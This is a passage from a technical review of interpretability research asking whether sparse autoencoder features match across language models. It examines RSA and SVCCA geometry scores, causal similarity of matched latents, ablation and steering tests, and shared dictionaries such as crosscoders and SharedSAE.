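The same thing could happen between two models if someone trained the map so that a direction carried from one model to the other produced the desired output, because the training would reward any pair of directions that did so. Procrustes and ridge maps fitted only to activations are less prone to this, since the fitting doesn't use the output. Fixing the map before choosing which features to test preserves that advantage.

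## Are matched features arranged in the same way in both models?

Activation correlation pairs latents by when they fire and ignores their directions in each model's space, so those directions can be compared separately. If the latents for "joy" and "love" point in similar directions in one model, their partners may also point in similar directions to each other in the second model, even if the two spaces differ in width and orientation. Lan and colleagues call this hypothesis analogous feature universality. If it holds, it would help explain why a fitted map can carry a steering vector from one model to another.

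Matching uses only activations, while the directions come from the decoder's weights, so agreement between the directions is new evidence. Lan and colleagues test for it with two measures that are unaffected by rotation. Researchers usually apply both to a layer's activations, with one row per input, but here each row is the direction of a matched latent.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It has three steps:

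1. In model X, compute the distance between the directions of every two matched latents, $D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$.
2. Do the same for their partners in model Y, in the same order.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, which compares only the order of the distances.

Suppose model X has latents for "joy" at (0, 0), "love" at (3, 0) and "tax" at (0, 4). Their partners in model Y are at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9). The coordinates look unrelated, but the distances agree:

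| | joy–love | joy–tax | love–tax | RSA with model X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Model Y, correct partners | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Model Y, partners of "love" and "tax" swapped | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Model Y, partners of "joy" and "tax" swapped | 10 | 8 | 6 | −1 |

The average score over all six possible pairings is exactly 0, and the average over all possible pairings is 0 for any number of latents. With only three latents, a random pairing has a one in six chance of a perfect score. Chance matters far less with three thousand latents, because there are about 4.5 million distances.

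RSA is sensitive to wrong pairs because a distance is only comparable if both of its latents are matched correctly. If 30% of the pairs are wrong, only 49% of the distances are comparable, and the score falls by about half.

### Comparing axes of variation

The second measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) provides code for it. Each of the $n$ rows of a matrix $X$ is the direction of a matched latent, and the same row of $Y$ is the direction of its partner.

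1. Find the axes along which the rows of each matrix vary most, and drop the rest as noise.
2. Find a weighted combination $a$ of the axes in $X$ and a combination $b$ of the axes in $Y$ that make the two resulting lists of $n$ numbers correlate as strongly as possible: $\rho_1 = \max_{a,b} \operatorname{corr}(Xa, Yb)$. Then look for further combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. Average the correlations.

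For a group of emotion words, one combination might form an axis from pleasant to unpleasant. If both models have this axis and their latents fall in the same order along it, the correlation is high.

SVCCA is a looser test than RSA because it also ignores stretching. Without the first step, it would give all six pairings in the three-latent example a perfect score, since some linear map turns any triangle into any other. The same happens whenever the analysis keeps $n - 1$ axes in each model, so for 24 latents in a space of 512 dimensions, the score means little unless the first step removes most of the axes.

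### From all latents to a selected fifth

Lan and colleagues compared models that share a tokenizer. The main pairs were Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. They used published SAEs, with 32,768 latents for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. They used 30,000 tokens of OpenWebText for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama.

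A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only two or three times in the Gemma sample, so its best match may be a coincidence. Tripling the Pythia sample to 90,000 tokens gave similar scores in all but one layer, where Lan and colleagues suspect matching errors.

They gave each latent of the smaller model its best match in the larger one, then removed:

- pairs with a correlation below 0.1;
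- pairs with a space, line break, padding token or common punctuation mark among their five strongest tokens, which they call non-concept features;
- pairs with no shared token among the five strongest;
- many-to-one pairs, in which several latents have the same partner.

These filters usually kept about 20% of the pairs, and kept between 10% and 30% in most comparisons. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the many-to-one filter reduced the remaining pairs from 8,170 to 4,796, out of an original 32,768.

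The filters can change the scores considerably. In one test, Lan and colleagues matched two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same small model. The SVCCA score was 0.73 for all pairs. Removing the pairs for full stops and padding raised it to 0.94, while removing pairs for seven other tokens, chosen at random, left it at 0.73. The researchers suggest that punctuation latents may respond to the preceding text. A latent that fires on "!" after a name could match one that fires on "!" after a word about food, even though they represent different things.

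This is a reasonable motive for the filter, but the scores then describe the pairs most likely to agree. If a fifth of the latents have similar geometry, the other four fifths may have different geometry, poor matches or no matches.

### The scores

Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. The SVCCA score was 0.70 for matched latents and 0.009 for the same latents paired at random. The corresponding RSA scores were 0.195 and 0.0004. Middle layers were more similar across the two models than early or late ones, and layer 0 scored no better than chance against any layer of the other model. For layer 25 of the two Llama models, the SVCCA score was 0.3, with 7% of pairs kept.

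Even closely related models do not score much higher than an RSA of 0.195. Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version reached only 0.25 at layer 12, with an SVCCA of 0.84. One likely reason is that unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. If all directions had length 1, most distances in Gemma 2 2B would fall between about 1.40 and 1.43, so their ranking depends largely on tiny differences.

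The SVCCA ceiling is uncertain. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70M from different seeds, and the average SVCCA score between them at the same layer was only 0.376, well below the 0.94 from the small model. They attribute the low score to training on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the published Pythia SAEs.

*Semantic Convergence* repeats the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and 9B with a different one-to-one rule, which matches the most correlated pair of latents first, then the most correlated pair among those that remain, and so on. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, again in the middle layers. The result therefore holds under a different matching rule, but this comparison doesn't show whether it extends to other models.

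#### Groups of related words

Lan and colleagues also tested smaller groups of latents. They had GPT-4 list words for a concept such as emotions, removed ambiguous ones by hand, and selected the pairs whose strongest tokens included a listed word. As a baseline, they shuffled the partners within each group 1,000 times. The results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M were:

| Group | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
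|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The shuffled RSA was 0.00 in every group. Month names, which have no SVCCA score in this comparison, had an RSA of 0.76. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, SVCCA ranged from 0.30 for nature to 0.66 for people and roles. Countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.07).

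*Semantic Convergence* reports similar tests on combined groups. "Nature and people" scored 0.63, but "country and people" scored 0.03. The paper suggests that the second combination is less natural. The p-value of 0.02 it lists for that score cannot mean that the pairs agreed better than chance, because the shuffled average was higher, at 0.13.

### What an SVCCA score of 0.7 may measure

Small groups get higher SVCCA scores by chance. The average score after shuffling is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.15 for 24, so raw scores from groups of different sizes are not comparable.

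The shuffled scores also suggest that SVCCA's first step left only one axis in each model. If so, each shuffled score should be close to the average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers, which is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. For the six groups in the table, this formula gives 0.05, 0.07, 0.12, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.16, almost exactly the shuffled scores. With ten axes in each model, the shuffled score for 228 pairs would be about 0.18 instead of 0.05.

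If so, a score of 0.7 means the latents fall in a similar order along one main axis in each model. The score is still well above chance, but this is a much narrower finding than a shared arrangement of features. It would also explain why SVCCA can be high while RSA, which depends on the distances between all pairs of latents, is low.

A score based on one axis could be unstable, because a small cluster of latents can determine which axis comes first. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues found the SVCCA score of 0.03 for pairs with a mean correlation of 0.6, so a researcher cannot infer similar geometry from good activation matches.

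Gröger and colleagues offer a way to correct scores for group size. They take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed and rescale the real score $s$ so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

With one axis per model, $\tau$ is about 0.40 for 24 pairs and 0.13 for 228 pairs. The score for emotions then falls from 0.83 to 0.71, and the score for time from 0.59 to 0.53. The Gemma score for countries, which is based on 21 pairs, falls to 0.

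### Is the agreement only about words?

The correction does not account for the word matches that shuffling destroys. Every pair that passes the filters shares a strong token, so a latent for "pain" usually has a partner for "pain", while random pairing gives it a partner for "smile" or "calm". A score above the shuffled baseline shows that the pairing carries information, but not that the geometry agrees beyond the identity of the words.

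Repeated words alone can produce a positive score. The 24 emotion latents of Pythia-70M cover only 13 words, with four latents for "free" and four for "pain". Of the 276 distances between the latents, about 19 are between latents for the same word. Suppose these are the shortest distances in both models and all the others are unrelated. If $p$ is the share of same-word distances, the expected RSA is

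$$3p(1-p) = 3 \times 0.069 \times 0.931 \approx 0.19$$

The reported score was 0.46, so repeated words could explain part of the agreement but probably not all of it. For month names, spreading the 32 latents evenly over 12 months gives 0.16, far below the reported 0.76. For countries, spreading 32 latents evenly over the 19 listed names gives 0.08, close to the reported 0.10.

The months are therefore the best evidence of shared geometry between different words. They also fit earlier work, cited by Lan and colleagues, that found month features arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But even this agreement may come from how the words are used, because "June" and "July" occur in similar contexts and any model that represents words by their contexts should place them close together.

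The comparison that Lan and colleagues made with a randomised Pythia model is only a partial answer, because so few pairs survived the filters. Two further tests would be more direct:

- **Shuffle partners only within a word.** The four "free" latents would exchange partners with one another and nobody else. If the score barely changed, the geometry would reflect only which word each latent responds to. This resembles the restricted permutations that Gröger and colleagues recommend for clustered data.
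- **Compare with simple word vectors.** A researcher could measure the distances between the same words in a basic word-embedding model and check whether the two language models agree on anything that those distances do not predict.

It is also unclear whether features that share a concept are arranged more similarly across models than other well-matched features. Lan and colleagues found that every concept group scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size. But the latents in the random sets were not well matched across models, so the higher scores could come from the shared concept, the better matching, or both. They suggest comparing each group with an equally large set of strongly correlated pairs on mixed topics, but have not done so.

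Comparing nearest neighbours may work better than SVCCA or RSA. For each latent, a researcher could take its ten nearest latents and find what fraction of their partners are among the ten nearest to that latent's own partner. With $n$ pairs, the fraction expected by chance is $10/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the models. Gröger and colleagues compared language and vision models this way, using inputs instead of latents. The agreement on neighbours survived their correction, but the apparent convergence in SVCCA as models grew did not. Comparing neighbours would also leave out the millions of distances between unrelated latents that dominate RSA.

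### What Lan and colleagues claim

Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar. They say that many other parts are not, and that they cannot tell whether the models or the SAEs are responsible. They did not check for splitting or absorption. They also warn that a latent's strongest tokens are only one indication of what it represents, so two latents that share a token may still have different functions.

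The sample is also narrow. The two models in each pair share a tokenizer, and most pairs come from the same family, with SAEs of equal or similar size. Models with different training data and tokenizers could have less similar geometry.

### Directions in a shared dictionary

Ognev and colleagues provide a test on less closely related models. Their shared dictionary covers four models from different developers and pairs latents by number, so it needs neither a search for partners nor a filter for shared words. They compared the decoder directions of the latents that all four models use:

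| Measure | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| RSA | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The RSA score is higher than the 0.195 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, although those two models are more alike. More accurate feature matching could explain this, since wrong pairs lower RSA steeply. Training the models' latents together may also have made their directions more similar.

The two studies' SVCCA scores are not comparable. A shuffled score of 0.17 is far too high for a single axis with thousands of latents. If the set contains 7,000 to 11,000 latents, that score suggests roughly 300 to 400 axes per model. A high score is harder to reach when it is averaged over so many axes, so 0.34 is not necessarily weaker evidence than 0.70 from one axis. Corrected for chance, the 0.34 would be about 0.2.

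Ognev and colleagues consider these results weaker evidence than their results on which latents each model selects. Comparing directions has the advantage that the scores do not depend on the TopK rule, which can make latents fire together by construction. But the word problem remains, because shuffling the pairs again separates latents that respond to the same word. Shuffling only among latents that respond to the same word would test this, and it requires only the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly, not written labels.

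## Does a matched pair do the same work in both models?

Activation correlation compares when two latents fire, and decoder geometry compares how their directions are arranged. Neither measures what a model does once a latent fires. Suppose two models each have a latent for the word "not". One model might use it mainly to predict "only", as in "not only", and the other to reverse the sentiment of the sentence. The two latents would correlate almost perfectly, but removing them would change the models' outputs in different ways.

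### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities for latents from two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the latents' directions. Activation similarity is the uncentred cosine of their activations, which is close to the Pearson correlation for sparse latents. Causal similarity compares how removing each latent changes the output.

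Let $a(x)$ be the model's activation vector on input $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the model, which turns that vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x)$ and direction $d_j$, removing it changes the logits by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

Causal similarity is the cosine between the changes for latents $j$ and $k$, taken over all inputs and all logits together:

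$$s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle e_j, e_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

In the examples below, the activation vector has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the rest of the model computes a single output from them.

| Directions | Firing | Output | Decoder | Activation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | Never together | $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
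| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Always together, in proportion | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Always together, in proportion | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) | Always together, in proportion | $x_2$ | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The first row could describe two latents for positive sentiment, one that fires when the sentiment is mild and one that fires when it is strong. The second row is the opposite case. Suvorikova and colleagues use constructions like these to prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

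In the last row, the directions are almost parallel, but the output depends only on the small part in which they differ. Removing one latent lowers the output and removing the other raises it.

#### Why activation similarity sets a ceiling

The three similarities are connected if the rest of the model is roughly linear. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ in the activation vector always changes the logits by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the same matrix for every input. Removing latent $j$ then changes the logits by $-h_j(x)\,Jd_j$. The activation varies with the input and the vector $Jd_j$ does not, so the average product of two latents' effects splits into two factors:

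$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle e_j, e_k\rangle = \mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]\;\langle Jd_j, Jd_k\rangle$$

Dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

$$s_{\text{caus}} = s_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

If two latents have activations (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1), their activation similarity is 0.9. If their effects on the logits have a cosine of 0.6, their causal similarity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects across a text, but two that always fire together can have identical, unrelated or opposite effects.

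Absorption can give matched latents opposite effects. Suppose two SAEs each have a "lion" latent, but the second SAE's latent also represents the initial letter. Both latents fire on the same tokens with exactly proportional activations, so their activation similarity is 1. If the initial letter adds 2 to some logit and the animal subtracts 1, removing the first SAE's latent raises the logit by 1. Removing the second SAE's latent takes away both contributions and lowers the logit by 1, so the causal similarity is −1.

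#### When the ceiling fails

In a real model, $J$ depends on the input. Suppose two latents fire together on one token and each fires alone on a different token, all with equal strength. Their activation similarity is 0.5. If the later layers respond to them only on the shared token, removing them has an effect only there, and their causal similarity can be 1. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a bound for this case that gives more weight to positions where the output responds strongly.

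Removing a whole latent may also be too large a change for a linear approximation. If the output is $z + Kz^3$, its slope at zero is 1 for any $K$, so the approximation predicts that moving $z$ from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 1, but the actual drop is $1 + K$. The ceiling is therefore a guide to what to expect, and a researcher still has to remove the latents and measure the result.

### From one model to two

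With two models, decoder similarity is no longer defined, because the directions are in different spaces. The rest of the model also differs, so there are two matrices, $J_X$ and $J_Y$. The same derivation still works if both produce scores for the same list of tokens:

$$s_{\text{caus}} = s_{\text{act}} \times \cos(J_X d_j, J_Y d_k)$$

The ceiling matters more between different models because activation similarities are lower. Ognev and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.45 between different models. At that value, the linear approximation limits causal similarity to about 0.45, even if both latents push the output in the same direction whenever they fire.

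Models with different tokenizers do not score the same list of tokens. A researcher can restrict the comparison to aligned positions and to tokens that have the same text in both vocabularies, but this loses some effects. For example, if one tokenizer has a token for "stratigraphic" and the other starts the word with "strat", the comparison may miss that both latents promote the same word.

### How to test a matched pair

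A direct test would have five steps:

1. Choose the pairs on one set of documents and run the test on another.
2. In each model, subtract the latent's contribution, $h_j(x)\,d_j$, from the residual stream and leave the rest of the vector alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
3. At each aligned position, record how much the logit of every shared token changes, and subtract the average change, since adding a constant to all logits does not affect the prediction.
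4. Compute the cosine between the two models' changes over all positions and tokens.
5. Repeat the test with the latents amplified instead of removed.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sets out a similar test for two SAEs of one image encoder. It divides the squared distance between the two effects by the squared size of the first, and a pair passes if this error is at most 0.25. When the effects are equal in size, passing requires a cosine of at least 0.875. Between different models, the cosine is the better measure because one model may respond more strongly. If the second effect has the same direction as the first but is twice as large, the cosine is 1, but the pair fails the paper's test with an error of 1.

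#### Two mismatched controls

The natural control replaces the partner in model Y with an unrelated latent that fires equally often and equally strongly. A matched pair would have higher causal similarity than this control just because its two latents fire on the same tokens. The unrelated latent fires on different tokens, so its activation similarity is close to zero and its causal similarity should be too.

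A stricter control keeps the positions where the partner fires and its strength at each one, but replaces its direction with that of an unrelated latent. This control is needed because different disturbances at the same position can have similar effects. For example, after "United", almost any damage to the residual stream might make "States" less likely in both models. If the real partner scores 0.5 and the substituted directions average 0.4, most of the agreement comes from where the latents fire.

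#### Why removal is not enough

Removing a latent can have little effect even when the model uses it, because other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) demonstrates this with SAE latents in GPT-2 for the name that should come next in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Removing 15 of these latents reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still got 98% of the prompts right. If both latents in a matched pair have backups like this, removing either one will have only a tiny effect, and comparing those effects will reveal little about whether the latents do the same work.

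Amplifying a latent usually produces a larger effect than removing it, but it can push the model into a state that no real text produces. Doing both is a useful check, since they should have opposite effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested both on latents involved in translation in Gemma 2 2B. An automated search found 22 latents in all four of its settings, which varied the languages of the prompt, source and translation. Only one of the 22 consistently improved translation quality when amplified and reduced it when removed. These latents recurred across settings in a single model, not across models, but recurrence was a poor guide to function, and correlation might be just as poor.

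### Comparing output weights

Bricken and colleagues made the earliest comparison of effects in 2023, without using interventions. They compared latents in their one-layer transformers by output weights as well as by activations. With only one layer, an MLP latent acts on the logits almost directly. Multiplying its direction by the model's output matrices gives a weight for each token in the vocabulary, showing how much the latent promotes or suppresses that token. Because the two models share a vocabulary, these lists of weights can be correlated.

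*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* later applied both measures to larger models before and after fine-tuning. The results were mostly consistent with how well the base model's SAE worked on the fine-tuned model. The exception was Gemma-2b, where some latents seemed to transfer although the SAE as a whole performed badly.

Another version of Chen and colleagues' stitching study, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), combines activations with output weights. At each position, it multiplies the latent's activation by its output weight for the actual next token. It then correlates these scores across two models and compares the results with random SAEs.

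Suppose two latents fire equally on every "United", and the next word is "States" half the time and "Kingdom" the other half. One latent promotes only "States" and the other only "Kingdom". Their activations correlate at 1, but their scores are never both above zero at the same position, so the scores correlate at about zero.

Output weights capture only part of what a latent does in a deeper model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes the direct effect of changing a unit, with all other units held constant, from the total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. Output weights estimate the direct effect at the latent's own position. An early-layer latent may work mainly through later layers or through attention at later positions, so two such latents could have similar output weights but very different total effects.

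### Removing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons, which recur across models, are also important to the models' predictions. In their five GPT2-small models, they set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured the increase in loss and the change in the predicted distribution. They then did the same for non-universal neurons.

Removing the universal neurons, 5 to 6% of the total, changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues write that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. That would mean GPT-2 works almost normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off, which is hard to believe. The control may have removed only a sample of these neurons.

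The study also doesn't describe matching the two groups by how often or how strongly their neurons fire, so universal neurons could matter more because they have larger outputs, not because they recur. The bigger limitation for judging matches is that the study measures how much each model changes but doesn't compare the changes that two matched neurons cause. One neuron in a pair could be essential for closing brackets and the other for predicting verbs, and both would count as important.

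*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that models do not use most of the similarity between their representations to produce answers. Removing a subspace associated with correct answers from eight models changed an average of only 5.5% of their answers on 224 problems that at least 10 of 14 models had answered correctly. Redundancy could also explain this small effect. But in a test on 30 problems, removing the most influential attention head changed 20% of the answers in some models and 43 to 63% in others, so the models were not robust to all damage.

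### One latent in four models

Ognev and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what shared latents do. Their shared dictionary let them intervene on the same latent in all four models.

They first gave each labelled latent two scores that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov introduced in 2025. Roughly, the input score measures how well a latent detects its characteristic tokens in the text, and the output score measures how well amplifying the latent makes the model produce those tokens. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. If a latent has a strong effect on the output in one model, its counterpart in another therefore tends to have a strong effect too. This does not show that the effects are the same, because two latents can have similar output scores while promoting different tokens.

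The second test used written labels. An automated method rated labels for 100 latents separately in each model. The ratings for a latent's input agreed very well across models, and the rating for its effect agreed much less:

| Rating | What it measures | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the label identifies the latent | 0.93 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the latent fires on the concept | 0.92 |
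| Purity | Whether it fires on little else | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the latent produces the described behaviour | 0.37 |

These figures are for a single label shared by all four models. When the researchers instead chose the clearest of four labels, each written from one model's activations, the correlation for faithfulness was 0.46.

Part of the gap could be measurement error. If two measurements of faithfulness in the same model correlated at 0.5, the correlation of 0.37 between models would be 0.74 without the noise. Repeating the measurement would show how much of the gap is error.

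#### The words a latent promotes

In the third test, Ognev and colleagues compared the latents' effects directly. For each of 280 latents, they added the latent's direction to the residual stream at four times its typical strong activation, then listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched latents and 0.00 for mismatched ones, where 1 would mean identical lists. Latents firing in the same places cannot explain this agreement, because the researchers added each direction regardless of where its latent normally fires.

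The overlap probably understates the similarity, because the test counts translations as different tokens. For example, a latent for geological layers promotes "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. But mismatched latents are an easy baseline to beat, because two unrelated lists of 30 tokens from a large vocabulary will almost never overlap. Comparing the geology latent with one for mining would be a harder test of whether the models share that particular feature or just its general topic.

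#### Steering

Ognev and colleagues also steered each model with 12 latents, ten for high-level concepts and two for particular words. They added the latent's direction at every position while the model continued 16 prompts. A dose of 1 equals the latent's own strong activation in that model. A panel of language models, which were not told the condition, then judged whether the concept appeared and rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

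| Dose | Increase in share of texts with the concept | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 3.0 to 3.3, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 unsteered |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 2.2 to 2.7, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 unsteered |
| 4 | about 0.5 | fluency collapses |

The coherence figures exclude Gemma, whose text scored only 1.0 to 1.8 even without steering. Steering with random latents at the same strength changed the share by no more than 0.04 at any dose, so the effect depends on the direction of steering and not just its size. The three models of equal width responded almost identically at each dose.

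The latents for geological layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models at a dose of 2. Those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and years in citations did not work at any dose. Month names were also the best evidence that different models arrange their latents similarly, so even when the geometry agrees strongly, a latent that detects something may not make the model write it.

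Ognev and colleagues conclude that functional alignment is partial, which is a fair reading. Their evidence is good for broad topics, but we cannot tell from 12 chosen latents how often alignment holds across a dictionary of 32,768.

### Side effects that transfer between models

A latent can also affect words unrelated to its label. If two latents' directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding the first with strength 10 also adds 4 along the second. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) calls this interference and tests whether different models have the same side effects.

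The first experiments used Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, with published SAEs of 32,768 latents, and searched for pairs of latents with unrelated labels but overlapping directions. Steering with one latent of such a pair shifted the model's predictions towards words associated with the other, and the shift was larger when the directions overlapped more. Many similar pairs occurred in both models.

The researchers then used pairs common to the two small models to influence larger Llama and Gemma models, without SAEs for those models. For some categories, including places and science, text associated with an interfering latent shifted the larger models' predictions more than random text did. In the prompt experiments, this advantage was usually a few percentage points, far smaller than the effect of text about the target itself. Several other categories showed no clear transfer.

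Gong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that superposition is not random and that interference could allow covert manipulation of models. The results on larger models support only a weaker version of the first claim. Text from weakly interfering latents sometimes worked as well as text from strongly interfering ones, which would be surprising if interference were the cause.

Ordinary associations between words might explain some of the transfer. Two language models checked 459,229 of the shared pairs for a hidden connection, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate comparison of strongly and weakly interfering pairs with equally similar labels, a language model chose the strongly interfering pair as more related 64.3% of the time. One pair linked Beethoven with expressions of frustration, which may occur together because of his deafness. Any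 model trained on similar text could learn such an association, even if it arranges features in superposition differently.

A latent's label may leave out part of its effect. Two latents with the same label could promote the same expected words but affect other words differently, so a causal test should cover the whole vocabulary the two models share.

### Why matching labels do not settle the question

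Ognev and colleagues also had 90 of their shared latents labeled independently in each of the four models. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. The labels describe only the passages that activate each latent most, not its effect on the output, so their agreement doesn't show that the latents do the same thing in each model.

The labels are also not independent of the activation correlation. The researchers chose most of these latents partly because their activations correlated well across models, so the labeller often saw many of the same passages for each model, which made similar labels almost certain.

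Labels can also be too broad to distinguish latents. "Legal language" would fit both a latent that promotes "plaintiff" and one that promotes "hereby". Conversely, different labels may describe the same latent. One shared latent was labeled "marijuana or drug-related terms" in two models and "food or drug-related terms" in a third.

A second label, based on the tokens that become more likely when the latent is amplified, would provide separate evidence. For the month latents, the first label would be "month names" in every model, but the second might differ between models or have no clear meaning.

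## Does training one dictionary for several models remove the need to match?

Training one dictionary on several models at once removes the need to search for matching features, because each latent is meant to represent the same feature in every model. Researchers still have to check that it does. Training rewards agreement between the models, so that agreement is weaker evidence of a shared feature than agreement between separately trained SAEs. Training can also cause the opposite error, making a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

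### Four shared dictionaries

The methods differ in which models choose the active latents and in what the loss rewards.

**Crosscoder.** Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder but only one list of activations, $f$, to which all the models contribute:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{\text{enc}}^m h_m(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_m(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^m f(x) + b_m$$

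The loss rewards reconstructing every model with few active latents. If $d_i^m$ is the direction of latent $i$ in model $m$, training minimises

$$\sum_m \lVert h_m - \hat h_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

In a shared dictionary, a latent has the same activation for every model, so there are no separate activations to correlate. Researchers instead compare the lengths of the latent's directions, one for each model. If the direction is long in one model and has a length close to zero in the other, they count the latent as exclusive to the first.

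Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups when compared by the lengths of their decoder vectors for the two models. Four to five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation.

**Universal SAE.** Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for three image models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. At each training step, one model is chosen at random. Its activations alone determine which latents are active, and the decoders must reconstruct all three models' activations from those latents. Each model's activations can therefore be encoded separately after training, so we can test whether the latents fire together across models. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often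 in all three models. But on average only 27 to 34% of a latent's firings in one model coincided with firings in both others, so similar firing rates are a poor guide to whether latents fire together.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects the same latents for all the models. It adds up the models' scores for each latent and keeps the latents with the highest totals. Each model then has its own activation strengths for these latents. The loss trains each model's latent activations to reconstruct that model and also the others, the latter being called cross-reconstruction.

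**SharedSAE.** Ognev and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They scale each model's scores to the same overall length before adding them, because Gemma otherwise supplied 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, one random model selects the latents alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. For $N$ models, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(h_m, \hat h_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq n} E(h_n, \hat h_{m \to n})$$

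where $E$ is the squared error relative to the squared length of the target, and $\hat h_{m \to n}$ is model $n$'s vector reconstructed from model $m$'s activations. The shared dictionary retains 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explain.

### Agreement by construction

When all models share one selection of active latents, the same latents fire in every model, whatever they represent. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, and only the one with the higher total score may fire at each position. Model X gives them scores of 5 and 1, and model Y gives them 1 and 3. The totals are 6 and 4, so the first latent fires in both models, although Y's scores alone would have selected the second. A correlation computed from these activations counts the position as agreement.

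Ognev and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with each model selecting alone, for dictionaries trained on their four language models. The overlap is the number of a latent's 50 strongest positions that are the same in two models, and all figures are medians:

| Dictionary | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, each model alone | Overlap, joint selection | Overlap, each model alone |
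|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 | 34 | 0 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 | – | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 | – | 13.5 |

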